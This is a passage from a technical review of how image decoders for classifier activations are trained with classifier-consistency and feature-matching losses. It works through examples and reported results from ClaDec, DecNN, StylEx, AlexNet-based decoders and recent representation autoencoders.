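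The paper's figures show that the decoder matters at least as much as the network's features. Training ResNet50 differently raised its label agreement from 63 to 68 per cent, whereas the change to the decoder's input network described earlier lowered SwinV2's by 26 points. The paper nevertheless attributes ResNet50's less accurate colours and textures mainly to its features, because ConvNeXt and SwinV2 did much better with the same kind of decoder.

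*Readout Representation* searches for a matching image using an image-generating network that has not learned from any photographs, so specific detail in the result has to come from the activation. The paper also shifts the activations of VGG19, an older convolutional classifier, away from their original values before inverting them. In early and middle layers, the recovered images stayed faithful even when the shifts were substantial. These layers evidently store the image very redundantly, so a decoded image may have lost very little even if its activation is some distance from the original's.

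## What happens when the decoder is also trained to preserve the prediction?

One way to keep decoded images from changing class is to run each of them through the network while the decoder is training, and to penalise a wrong or changed class. The part of the loss that does this is the classifier-consistency term. Together with the squared pixel error it gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - g(h)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\ell\bigl(f(g(h)),\,t\bigr).$$

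Here t is the output the network should produce for the decoded image, ℓ measures how far the network's actual output is from t, and λ is the weight of the term.

### How the term reaches the decoder's weights

Researchers use cross-entropy or the KL divergence for ℓ because both respond to any change in the network's probabilities. The simplest choice would be 1 for a changed label and 0 otherwise, but gradient descent cannot use it. A tiny change to the decoder almost never moves an image across a class boundary, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

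Write x̂ for the decoded image, z for the class scores the network computes from it, q for the resulting probabilities and φ for the decoder's weights. For cross-entropy, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\phi\,\ell = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \hat{x}}\right)^{\!\top}(q - t).$$

The rightmost factor, q − t, shows which class scores are too high and which are too low. The middle factor converts these errors into a direction of change for each pixel, and the left factor converts the pixel directions into changes to the decoder's weights. The middle factor depends on the classifier's weights, but training doesn't change those weights.

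In the example of the stroke that turns an O into a Q, the classifier adds up the 12 stroke pixels and subtracts 4.8, and the logistic function can turn this score into a probability. If the decoder deletes the stroke, the score is −4.8 and the probability of a Q is 0.8 per cent. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then about −0.99 for each stroke pixel and exactly zero for the other 1,012 pixels. When the stroke is back at full contrast, the gradient for each stroke pixel is only −0.008. The cross-entropy term therefore acts only on pixels that affect the score, however few they are, and its gradient is close to zero once the classifier gives the correct class a high probability.

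### The true label or the network's own output

The target t can be the original image's true label or the network's output f(x) for that image. Schneider and Vlachos use the true label in an extended version of ClaDec, and Wu and colleagues use it in their recursive DecNN. For future work, Wu and colleagues suggest that a decoded image should map to the same label as f(x), which would make the network's output the target.

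The two targets, f(x) and the true label, conflict when the network is wrong. Suppose it gives a photographed sandal a probability of 70 per cent for sneaker and 30 per cent for sandal, and the decoded image receives the same probabilities. If the target is f(x), q − t is zero and the term does not change the picture. If the target is the true label, q − t is 0.7 for sneaker and −0.7 for sandal, so training lowers the sneaker score and raises the sandal score. If training succeeds, a user who wants to know why the network classified the sandal as a sneaker gets a picture that the network would correctly classify as a sandal.

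This conflict may seldom arise during training, because researchers often train the decoder on the same images as the classifier, which usually classifies most of them correctly. On a new image, the decoder has only the activation h and no label. A decoder that perfectly minimized cross-entropy with the true labels would produce a picture whose class probabilities match the actual mix of classes among images with that activation. If the network assigns a 90 per cent probability to "sneaker" but only 70 per cent of those images are sneakers, the decoder's picture would get 70 per cent. The picture would correct the network's overconfidence, even though a user may want to see that overconfidence.

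The targets also differ on images that the network classifies correctly. Cross-entropy with a single label never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the decoded image's probability for that label towards 100 per cent, even if the original received only 70. The decoded image can therefore become a clearer example of its class than the original. Using the predicted label alone has the same drawback. Matching the full list of probabilities in f(x) avoids it, because the gradient is zero when the two lists are equal.

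### How much weight the term needs

The first case is a decoder that can compute any function of h. By the earlier error identity, moving its output a distance r from the expected pre-image adds r² to the expected squared error. If r is the distance to the nearest image with the right class, and each decoded image with the wrong class adds λ to the loss, the decoder corrects the class exactly when r² is smaller than λ. In the example with a mark on the left or the right, the correction adds 0.04m to the error, where m is the number of pixels in the mark. For a 12-pixel mark this is 0.48, so any λ above 0.48 is enough.

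A decoder with limited capacity can need far more. In the example with two numbers, it can render either x₁, with an expected squared error of 1 and 50 per cent agreement, or x₂, with an error of 100 and full agreement. It switches to the direction that decides the class only if

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda > 100, \quad\text{that is, if } \lambda > 198.$$

With only these two options, any λ below 198 has no effect. Just above 198, the decoder discards 99 per cent of the variance. Choosing between the two options at random for each image would give an error of 50.5 and 75 per cent agreement, but no value of λ makes this mixture better than both pure options. A real decoder can render many directions and should change more gradually. Even so, someone who tries only small weights could wrongly conclude that the term is useless.

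The right weight also depends on how the reconstruction loss is scaled. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every squared error by 65,025, while averaging the squared errors instead of summing them divides the loss by D. A weight that works in one paper may therefore be far too large or too small in another.

#### Diminishing returns

Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed classifier, the lowest achievable classification error rate is a convex function of the limits on distortion and unnaturalness, provided that the measure of unnaturalness is itself convex. The proof uses random mixtures like the one above, in which a coin toss for each image decides which of two restoration methods to use. The mixture's distortion and error rate are the averages of the two methods' values, so the best method at an intermediate limit must do at least as well as the mixture.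 The same argument covers label disagreement, which is also an average over images.

Convexity means that each equal increase in the permitted pixel error reduces the classification error rate by no more than the previous increase did. The example with two numbers is the limiting case, where every increase gives the same reduction. Liu and colleagues recommend including the classification error in the training objective whenever a fixed classifier will receive the restored images. They report that in their experiments on digits, giving classification more weight made the restored images look worse but easier to recognise.

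Work on image compression gives similar results. *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* reports large gains in accuracy for a small loss of pixel fidelity or visual quality in experiments on handwritten digits and photos of house numbers. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception-Classification Tradeoff* (2023) claims to prove a strict trade-off for images sent over a noisy channel, but that trade-off is between the transmission rate and the limits on distortion, unnaturalness and classification error. Neither result applies directly to frozen activations, because a compression system can also learn to store more class information in its code.

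### ClaDec with a classification loss

Schneider and Vlachos measured what happens to decoded images as the weight of the term rises. Their decoder minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \alpha\,\ell\bigl(f(\hat{x}),\,y\bigr),$$

where y is the true label and the classifier f is frozen. Dividing by 1 − α shows that this corresponds to λ = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.9 means a λ of 9 and α = 0.999 a λ of 999. They decoded the last convolutional layer and then trained a new classifier on the resulting images. The conference version, Schneider and Vlachos' first paper on ClaDec, identifies the data behind the VGG figures as Fashion-MNIST, and the ResNet figures appear to come from the same data. That version prints the values of α in reverse, against its own formula, so the table follows the journal version.

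| α | Pixel loss, VGG | New classifier's accuracy, VGG | Pixel loss, ResNet | New classifier's accuracy, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% | 12.2 | 89.8% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% | 13.3 | 90.9% |
| 0.99 | – | – | 19.0 | 91.1% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% | 34.5 | 91.1% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% | 416.5 | 91.2% |

For VGG, nearly all the accuracy gain comes from raising α from 0 to 0.9, which adds 1.9 points and increases the pixel loss by 11 per cent. Raising α to 0.999 triples the pixel loss and adds another 0.2 points, which is within the variation between the five runs. The last increase in α multiplies the pixel loss by eleven and does not improve accuracy. ResNet follows the same pattern. Convexity would predict these diminishing returns, but Liu and colleagues prove convexity only for a fixed classifier and suspect that it may fail for one that adapts to the images.

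At α = 1, where the pixel loss plays no part, people cannot recognise the images. A small share of pixel loss is enough to make the clothing recognisable, and the images become steadily sharper and more detailed as that share grows. The handles of decoded handbags vary in shape when α is near 0 and look much alike when it is large. Schneider and Vlachos interpret the similar handles as a prototype that the network has learned, and consider images with a larger α more faithful to the model. But the true-label target could also produce uniform handles, because it rewards any change that makes the network more certain of a handbag. The decoder may therefore have replaced a handle with a more typical one even if the network already classified the bag correctly with the original.

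The accuracies in the table come from new classifiers, so they do not measure label agreement. Only the α = 1 row clearly shows how the original network performs, because the training loss in that row is entirely that network's cross-entropy. For VGG, this loss is 0.01. Each misclassified image adds at least 0.69 to the total, because its true class has a probability of at most one half, so an average of 0.01 means that the network misclassifies at most about 1.4 per cent of images. But VGG itself misclassifies nearly one test image in ten, so the 0.01 was almost certainly measured on training images. The paper does not report how often the network keeps its label on new images.

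### Feeding decoded images back into the network

The recursive DecNN of Wu and colleagues applies a consistency term repeatedly. The network first processes the original image x. Training picks one of its eight layers at random, decodes that layer's activation into an image x̂₁, and feeds x̂₁ back into the network. It then picks a random layer from this second pass, decodes its activation into x̂₂, and continues in this way up to x̂₈. Written as a loss to minimise, the objective is

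$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y\mid f(x)) - \sum_{d=1}^{8}\gamma^{d}\log p\bigl(y\mid f(\hat{x}_d)\bigr) - \beta\sum_{d=1}^{8}\gamma^{d}\log p(x\mid \hat{x}_d).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, the second is the consistency term with the true label y, and the third compares every decoded image with the original pixel by pixel. With γ = 0.5, the weight halves at each round. The eight consistency weights sum to 0.996, so the decoded images together count about as much as the original in the classification part of the loss.

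Wu and colleagues reason that a good classifier should recognise the right class in a good reconstruction. They compare the procedure to data augmentation, in which a network trains on altered copies of its images. For example, in decoded images of celebrities wearing hats, the hats remain while the face shape or hair colour changes.

Classification accuracy on original images hardly changes, as the averages over three runs show.

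| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| DecNN | 97.8% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Recursive DecNN | 97.5% | 88.1% | 90.8% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a convolutional version of the recursive network did slightly worse than the standard network, at 89.5 per cent against 90.2. The main drawback is training time. One pass through CelebA takes 522 seconds, compared with 83 for a standard network, and Wu and colleagues report that training takes about six times as long on average. Most of the extra time comes from decoding rather than the consistency term, since a plain DecNN already takes 486 seconds. Both versions decode eight activations per image, and the extra passes through a small classifier add little time.

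Wu and colleagues do not directly test whether decoded images keep their labels, but one of their results shows that some do not. To measure uncertainty, they run an image through 30 random sequences of decodings and compute the entropy of the 30 predicted classes. On MNIST, a misclassified image has a higher entropy than a correctly classified one in about 87 per cent of pairs. If every decoded image kept the original's label, all the entropies would be zero and this figure would be 50 per cent. Labels therefore change more often on images that the network gets wrong, but Wu and colleagues do not report how many change.

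Even a high agreement rate would be hard to interpret here, because the gradient of the consistency term also updates the classifier. The classifier might learn to recognise a blurred sandal as a sandal, which would raise agreement without improving the pictures. ClaDec freezes the classifier, so training can change only the pictures.

In another experiment in the same paper, Wu and colleagues compared two targets. They added a term that ties the network's output on a decoded image to the output of a second, pretrained classifier, which receives either the same decoded image or the original. Using the original gives a fixed target of the same kind as f(x). On MNIST, accuracy was 97.2 per cent when the second classifier received the decoded image and 96.7 per cent when it received the original. The entropy score also separated misclassified from correctly classified images better when the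 second classifier received the decoded image, in 90 per cent of pairs against 83. Wu and colleagues conclude that requiring the decoded image to match the original's output at every layer is too strict, because images decoded from late layers differ so much from the original.

This warning applies more to training a classifier and decoder jointly, with f(x) as the target, than to training a decoder on a frozen classifier. When the classifier is frozen, the original image preserves the prediction at every layer, and a decoder that fails to do so doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy.

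### StylEx

StylEx uses the network's own output as its target. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by researchers at Google, describes it as a way to find the visual attributes a classifier relies on. It is built on StyleGAN2, an image generator with many internal settings called style coordinates. Some of these control a single attribute, such as the size of an animal's pupils.

StylEx does not decode the classifier's hidden activations. A separate encoder E compresses the image into a vector, and the generator receives that vector together with the classifier's output C(x). The encoder and generator train jointly on a sum of losses. They include the absolute pixel error, the perceptual distance LPIPS, the difference between the encoder's outputs for the original and generated images, and a discriminator's judgement of whether the generated image x′ looks real. The consistency term is

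$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)\bigr].$$

The paper motivates this term with photographs of the retina. A generator trained only to produce realistic retinas may omit subtle signs of disease, just as a decoder can omit the stroke on the Q. Nobody could then use its pictures to explain a classifier that detects the disease. The term should also keep the generator from drawing only one of the classes.

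The KL divergence in this formula puts the decoded image's probabilities first, whereas the definition used earlier puts the original's first, and the order changes the result. If the network gives the original 60 per cent for one class and 40 for another, and gives the decoded image 99 and 1, the divergence is 0.46 in StylEx's order and 1.18 in the other. StylEx's version therefore gives a smaller penalty when the classifier is more confident about the decoded image than about the original, whereas a single-label target gives no penalty for this.

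After training, StylEx changes one style coordinate at a time and records how the classifier's output responds. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the coordinates with the largest effects include those for an open or closed mouth, eye shape, and pointed or dropped ears. This step depends on the decoder preserving the prediction. If the classifier already labeled the unedited reconstruction of a cat as a dog, changing its ears would reveal little about the original decision. The paper applies the method to classifiers of animals, leaves, faces and retinas, and reports user studies in which people could understand the attributes.

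### Training on the task loss alone

The row for α = 1 in ClaDec's results shows what happens when the consistency term is the whole objective. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose such an objective in *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* to protect the privacy of people who send images to an online classifier. They aim to convert each image into one that only the intended classifier can use.

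Like StylEx, their system has its own encoder, so it does not decode the classifier's activations. The encoder compresses an image to 512 numbers, and the decoder turns these into a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A frozen classifier then labels the picture, and the cross-entropy between its prediction and the true label trains the encoder and decoder. The only other loss term keeps the 512 numbers close to a standard Gaussian, which limits how much information they carry. Neither term compares pixels. A mask also removes numbers that contribute little to the code or to the classifier's decision.

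Guo and colleagues trained one such system for each of four classifiers on CIFAR-100, and then gave its pictures to all four.

| Classifier used in training | Its accuracy on originals | Its accuracy on the new pictures | Best accuracy of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 85.5% | 70.1% | 1.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 83.6% | 68.6% | 1.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 88.3% | 72.2% | 1.0% |
| VGG16 | 76.6% | 67.9% | 1.0% |

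The intended classifier still classifies about seven pictures in ten correctly, while three others trained on the same classes and data get almost none right. Guessing among the 100 classes would give 1 per cent. Without the mask, the intended classifiers reached between 67 and 71 per cent and the others still averaged about 1 per cent, so the mask does not cause the difference.

The intended classifier's own accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points, perhaps because the encoder discarded class information or the decoder failed to render it. A decoder for the classifier's own activations would start with the predicted class already in h, so these figures do not limit how well it could do.

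The prediction-preserving term also helps preserve only the distinctions that its classifier makes. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues trained the system for a classifier that separates living things from objects, and that classifier reached 96.8 per cent accuracy on the new pictures. A second classifier, which distinguishes all ten classes, fell from 76.2 per cent on the originals to 17.6 per cent on the new pictures. This could be useful in a decoder of activations, since the picture should show what the network uses, but only the pixel loss helps preserve features that don't affect the decision.

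In *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024) start from labels instead of images. They train a generator, again without a pixel loss, to produce pictures that a frozen classifier assigns to a requested class. The classifier does so for more than 95 per cent of them, though they look unlike anything in its training data.

The decoded CIFAR-100 images may still contain class information even though the other classifiers fail on them. When Schneider and Vlachos trained a new VGG network on ClaDec's unrecognisable images, it reached 90.3 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Guo and colleagues did not retrain the other classifiers on the new images, but they expect that an attacker who retrained one could recover part of the accuracy. By contrast, the diffusion decoder had no consistency term, yet ResNet50 usually gave the images decoded from SwinV2's features the same label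 it gave the originals. Decoded images can therefore preserve the prediction of the network used in the loss whether or not other networks can classify them correctly.

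## What does matching internal features add, and what does it miss?

A consistency term compares only the classifier's final outputs. A feature-matching term compares activations from inside a network. Let Φ(x) be the activation that a chosen layer produces for an image x. The term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} = \lVert \Phi(g(h)) - \Phi(x)\rVert^2.$$

The feature-matching loss is usually added to a pixel loss, with its own weight μ. When Φ is the layer that the decoder inverts, the feature-matching loss equals the re-encoding error before division by ‖h‖², used here for training instead of as a test. When Φ returns its input unchanged, the loss is the squared pixel error.

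### Translating feature errors into pixel errors

Let δ = g(h) − x be the pixel error, which earlier sections called e. The Jacobian J of Φ at x is a table of derivatives. Its entry $J_{ij}$ gives the change in the i-th number of the activation per unit change in the j-th pixel value. For small errors, Φ(x + δ) ≈ Φ(x) + Jδ, and therefore

$$\lVert \Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x)\rVert^2 \approx \lVert J\delta\rVert^2 = \delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta.$$

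The squared pixel error is δᵀδ, so the two losses differ only by the matrix JᵀJ in the middle. This matrix weights each direction of pixel error by the square of the network's sensitivity to it. If the activation changes ten times as much along one direction as along another, an error of the same length adds a hundred times as much to the feature loss. Errors with Jδ = 0 add nothing to it, even if a person would notice them.

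If Φ is the sum of the 12 stroke pixels that the classifier uses to tell a Q from an O, deleting the stroke changes Φ by 9.6, which gives a squared feature loss of 92.2. Making the whole image 0.1 too bright changes Φ by only 1.2, which gives a loss of 1.44. Under the pixel loss, the brightness error was the larger of the two, at 10.24 compared with 7.68 for the missing stroke. However, errors in the other 1,012 pixels don't affect the feature loss at all.

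*Feature-Preserving Rate-Distortion Optimization in Image Coding for Machines* (Fernández-Menduiña, Pavez and Ortega, 2024) derives the same formula for image compression. It also adds ordinary squared error with a weight τ, which changes the matrix to JᵀJ + τI, where I is the identity matrix. Every direction then has a weight of at least τ, so every pixel error increases the combined loss. With a large τ, the combined loss behaves like a pixel loss.

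The formula is an approximation that can fail when errors are large, as they often are in decoded images. When Fernández-Menduiña and colleagues compressed image patches with a standard codec, the true distance between features did not always shrink as the codec used more bits. The example with a mark on the left or the right shows one way the formula can fail. Let Φ be the strength of the stronger side, as max pooling would compute it. If the original has its mark on the left and the decoder draws it on the right, Φ is 1 for both images and the feature error is zero. But the Jacobian at the original accounts only for changes on the left, where the mark has vanished, so the formula gives an error of 1.

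### Reversing the order of costs

In the example with two numbers, x₁ has variance 100, x₂ has variance 1, and the class is the sign of x₂. Suppose a layer of the network computes

$$\Phi(x) = (0.1\,x_1,\; 10\,x_2).$$

J is then diagonal with entries 0.1 and 10, so JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 100. The formula is exact here because Φ is linear. A decoder that can render only one of the two numbers has these expected losses.

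| Number dropped | Pixel loss | Feature-matching term | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 100% |
| x₂ | 1 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 50% |

When its weight μ is above 1, the feature-matching term makes the decoder keep x₂, the number that decides the class, and drop x₁ instead. With both terms in the loss, dropping x₁ adds 100 + μ to the loss, while dropping x₂ adds 1 + 100μ. The consistency term needed a weight above 198 in the same example, although the two weights are not in the same units.

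Feature matching works here only because the network amplifies the number that decides the class. If the later layers instead did not use 10x₂ and took the class from the sign of 0.1x₁, the feature-matching term would be unchanged and would still favour x₂. Label agreement would fall to 50 per cent, whereas the pixel loss alone would have given 100 per cent. The term cannot distinguish a strong middle-layer response that decides the class from one that every later layer discards.

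### How it differs from a consistency term

With 1,000 classes, a consistency term constrains at most 999 differences between class scores, while a middle layer can contain tens of thousands of numbers to match. The training signal is also denser. With x̂ again standing for the decoded image, the gradient of the feature-matching term with respect to the pixels of x̂ is

$$2\,J(\hat{x})^\top\bigl(\Phi(\hat{x}) - \Phi(x)\bigr),$$

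which need not fade once the class is safe. In the stroke example, the image that is 0.1 too bright gets a probability of 99.8 per cent for Q. Cross-entropy with the true label has a gradient of only −0.0025 for each stroke pixel, and it pushes towards even more brightness. The feature-matching gradient is 2.4 for each stroke pixel and pushes the brightness back down.

Feature matching needs no labels, since the original image supplies the target. A consistency term with f(x) as its target has the same advantage.

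If Φ is a layer of the network under study, only an exact match guarantees that the predicted class is preserved. The class can still change with a close match, for the same reason that it can with a low re-encoding error.

### Early or late, one layer or several

Early layers discard little, so matching one of them resembles a pixel loss with different weights. Late layers discard more, so the decoder doesn't have to reproduce irrelevant detail, but the loss doesn't constrain that detail either. Fernández-Menduiña and colleagues plotted the diagonal of JᵀJ over a photograph to see which pixels counted most. With the whole feature extractor of an object detector, the weight concentrated on the regions that mattered for detection. With only the first seven layers, the weight indicated those regions more coarsely.

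How low the term can go also depends on whether Φ comes before or after the layer that supplies h. A later layer in the same network computes its output from h, so h determines Φ(x) and an ideal decoder can bring the term to zero. But h does not generally determine an earlier layer's output, so images that share h can differ in Φ. The error identity then applies to features as it did to pixels, so the term is lowest when Φ(g(h)) is as close as possible to the average E[Φ(x) | h].

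Suppose the mark can be on the left or the right, and an early layer outputs the mark's strength on each side separately. The layer's average output is half strength on both sides, so a decoder that matches this layer draws the same two faint marks as before. A later layer that takes the larger of the two strengths outputs 1 for every original image. A full mark on either side matches that output exactly, while two faint marks give only 0.5.

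Researchers can also sum the feature-matching term over several layers, so that a small error goes unpenalized only if it changes the features in none of them. Johnson and colleagues did this in 2016 for style transfer and for enlarging images. Dosovitskiy and Brox, who worked on feature losses at the same time, point out that including low layers removes the need for a separate term to keep images natural. They think this suits tasks with a nearly perfect solution, such as slight enlargement, but not decoding activations that have lost much of the image. A possible explanation is that the decoder averages over low-level features that these activations don't determine.

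### Whose features?

Φ does not have to belong to the network under study. Using another network makes it possible to train the decoder for activations from a system that provides no gradients, but JᵀJ then reflects the other network's sensitivities.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with different comparison networks and found that the errors in the images depended on the network. Exemplar-CNN had learned to ignore changes of colour, and the autoencoder trained with its features did not reproduce colours exactly. With AlexNet's features, the images lost fine details such as flower petals and the sails of a ship. They suspect that the large stride in AlexNet's first layer caused this loss of detail.

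The most common choice today is LPIPS, a distance computed from the activations of a pretrained network and fitted to human judgements of similarity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced it and showed that distances between deep features match these judgements far better than older measures. This held across several architectures and for networks trained with or without labels. As a training loss, LPIPS rewards images that people find similar to the original, so it may give little weight to a detail that a particular classifier relies on but people overlook.

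### The AlexNet experiments

In their 2016 paper on feature-based losses, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained new decoders for AlexNet with a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{feat}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{img}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}.$$

The feature term compares activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which gave the best results in most cases. Many unnatural images have the same features as a given photograph, so the adversarial term rewards the decoder for images that a discriminator classifies as real. The last term, the squared pixel error, has a very small weight and is meant to stabilize training.

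In one experiment, images were decoded from the first fully connected layer using different combinations of pixel, feature and adversarial losses. The pixel loss alone gave the familiar blur. Adding the adversarial loss made the images sharp, but they showed different objects from the original. Pixel and feature losses together gave noisy images full of high-frequency patterns. Combining all three losses clearly worked best. Leaving out only the pixel loss changed the images little but made training more sensitive to its settings.

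Comparing the full loss with the version that lacks only the feature term isolates that term's contribution. Feature matching appears to make the sharp detail match the objects in the photograph, but the evidence is a few pictures judged by eye.

The paper also reports errors for the same layer, which the table below gives as percentages of the average distance between two different test images. These percentages are therefore not comparable with re-encoding errors divided by ‖h‖².

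| Method | Error in pixels | Error in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder, pixel loss only | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder, all three terms, AlexNet features | 55% | 48% |
| Decoder, all three terms, VideoNet features | 51% | 57% |

Measured by AlexNet's activations, an image from the pixel-trained decoder is almost as far from the original as an unrelated photograph would be. The combined loss reduces this distance by 31 points but adds 9 points of pixel error. We cannot attribute the whole reduction to the feature term, because the adversarial term was added at the same time, and more natural images may have more typical activations even without feature matching.

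The last two rows both include the adversarial term. VideoNet has AlexNet's architecture but was trained without labels to give frames of the same video similar features. Matching its features gained 22 of the 31 points, so most of the improvement did not require AlexNet's own features. Judging by the pictures, even an AlexNet with random weights was usable as the comparison network. The remaining 9 points are a rough estimate of what matching AlexNet's own features adds, because the weight of the feature term also depended on the comparison network.

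In a further test, Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded an activation into an image, passed the image through AlexNet, decoded the new activation, and repeated the process. With the combined loss, the images began to change noticeably only after four to eight rounds. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that images from the pixel-trained decoder quickly drifted away from the original. Stable images suggest stable features, but neither version gives the share of decoded images that kept their class.

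The earlier version contains a classification result for autoencoders trained on small unlabelled photographs. Replacing squared pixel error with the combined loss raised the pixel error from 15.3 to 21.5 per cent, but it also raised the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the codes from 34.6 to 52.3 per cent. Accuracy was still 50.1 per cent when the loss used features from Exemplar-CNN, which learned without class labels. The classifier's input was the codes, not the decoded images, so this shows that the combined loss trained a better encoder. That benefit does not apply when decoding a frozen classifier's activations, because the encoder is fixed.

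### Recent decoders for frozen encoders

Interest in decoding frozen encoders grew again in 2025, mainly for image generation. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, pair a frozen encoder such as DINOv2 with a trained decoder. A diffusion model then learns to generate activations, and the decoder turns these into pictures. The decoder's loss is

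$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{L1}(\hat{x},x) + \mathrm{LPIPS}(\hat{x},x) + 0.75\,\lambda\,\mathrm{GAN}(\hat{x},x).$$

L1 is the absolute pixel error, GAN is the adversarial term, and λ is recomputed during training from the gradients of the other terms to keep the adversarial term in proportion. The mixture is much the same as in 2016, except that the feature term comes from LPIPS instead of the encoder that supplies h. *RAE-AR* (2026) uses the same three terms for frozen DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE encoders.

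Zheng and colleagues measure reconstruction mainly by rFID, which compares the distribution of features in a set of decoded images with that in the originals. A lower score means a closer match. Their decoders score 0.49 with DINOv2, 0.53 with SigLIP2 and 0.16 with an MAE, against 0.62 for SD-VAE, a widely used autoencoder trained for reconstruction. These results refute the belief that such encoders keep too little detail for a good picture. But rFID is less informative about individual images, because it never pairs a decoded image with its original. A decoder that returned all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs in random order would have an rFID of zero, but only about one image in a thousand would show the right class.

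The paper also reports classification accuracies of 84.5 per cent for DINOv2, 79.1 for SigLIP2 and 68.0 for the MAE. These come from linear classifiers applied to the frozen encoder's activations, so they don't depend on the decoded images. *IDEAL* (2026) evaluates the first stage of its decoder, which reconstructs SigLIP2 features. The reconstructed features give 80.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 83.2 for SigLIP2 itself, but this classification also takes place before the image is produced.

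Some later improvements come from changing the decoder's input rather than its loss. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) combines the encoder's last several layers and gets better reconstructions. *DINO-Tok* (2025) adds a branch from the shallow layers and reports an rFID of 0.28, compared with 0.49 for Zheng and colleagues' DINOv2 decoder. These changes don't help show what one particular layer has kept, because the added detail comes from other layers.

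In *Sphere Encoder 2*, Yue, McLeish and colleagues (2026) change the loss. They train a decoder on activations from a frozen DINOv3 encoder, with varying amounts of noise mixed in. At low noise, the loss is L1 plus LPIPS. At high noise, the activation no longer determines the image, and a pixel loss would make the decoder average over the possible images. They therefore phase out the pixel loss at high noise and instead match the class scores that a ConvNeXt classifier gives to the decoded and original images. This is close to a consistency term without labels, since the target is the original image's scores, but it uses a classifier other than the encoder.

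With only this term at high noise, the decoded flowers kept their general content and varied in structure and style, but they had a waffle-like texture. Yue and colleagues explain that nothing in the loss yet pushed the decoder towards sharp, realistic textures, so they add a term to do this. Dosovitskiy and Brox had the same problem when they left out the adversarial term. Matching scores or features can keep the content close to the original without making the picture look natural.

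### Better pictures and better recognition

*One Layer Is Enough* (2025) describes a common combination of losses in which the pixel term preserves low-level detail, the perceptual term aligns high-level features with the original, and the adversarial term adds realistic texture. This is a reasonable account of each term's purpose, but testing whether the terms have these effects requires removing one at a time and measuring something other than appearance.

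*Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction* (2026) compares loss terms for recovering the inputs with which a diffusion model would reproduce a given photograph. L1 alone gave over-smoothed images. Adding SSIM, a measure of local image statistics, restored some texture, and then adding LPIPS, a perceptual loss, gave the best visual quality. This last step isolates the effect of LPIPS, but only on how the images look.

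The common evaluation measures have the same limitation. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) scores decoders for a frozen DINOv3 encoder by LPIPS, rFID, SSIM and PSNR (MSE on a logarithmic scale). A good LPIPS score is also weak evidence of a decoder's quality if LPIPS was part of its training loss.

Compression research has tested recognition more directly. *TransVFC* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between PSNR and how well a network could find and outline objects in compressed video, and trains its codec mainly on feature errors for that reason. Fernández-Menduiña and colleagues kept a standard codec and changed only the error measure it uses to choose block sizes, from squared error to δᵀ(JᵀJ + τI)δ, which weights pixel errors by the network's sensitivity. The codec then needed over 7 per cent fewer bits for the same accuracy in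 detecting and outlining objects. No adversarial term was involved, so the gain came from this weighting. The gain is modest, but choosing between two block sizes gives the codec far less freedom than a decoder has.

*ChannelTok* (2026) compresses ImageNet photographs to a variable number of tokens and classifies the reconstructions with a pretrained DINOv2 model. Accuracy rises steadily with the number of tokens, and rFID also improves. Because the number of tokens changes but the loss does not, this result does not show what the feature term contributes.

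*Where to Generate Touch* (2026) tests whether three published image tokenizers preserve the information a classifier needs to recognise materials in touch-sensor images. A probe trained on CLIP features of real images correctly classified 32.1 per cent of real images but only 22.0, 27.0 and 24.0 per cent of the three tokenizers' reconstructions. After retraining on reconstructions, it reached 31.7, 32.1 and 31.1 per cent. Almost all the usable information had therefore survived, but the reconstructions' CLIP features had shifted away from those the original probe was trained on. A feature-matching term computed with CLIP would penalise that shift during training, but one computed with a network insensitive to the shift would not.

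## Can a decoder satisfy the added terms without showing what the network used?

A consistency or feature-matching term rewards a decoded image for the response it produces in a network. People then look at the image and assume that what they see explains the response. They can be wrong, either because the response came from a pattern too faint or strange for them to notice, or because the decoder drew a convincing detail that the activation did not determine.

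### Patterns that only a network responds to

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network changes its decision. Training a decoder with a consistency term is much like searching for one. If the network misclassifies the expected pre-image, the correction that adds the least pixel error is the smallest change that restores the right class. People who construct adversarial examples also look for a very small change that produces a chosen class.

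For a linear score w·x + b, the shortest change that raises the score by Δ is

$$\delta = \frac{\Delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

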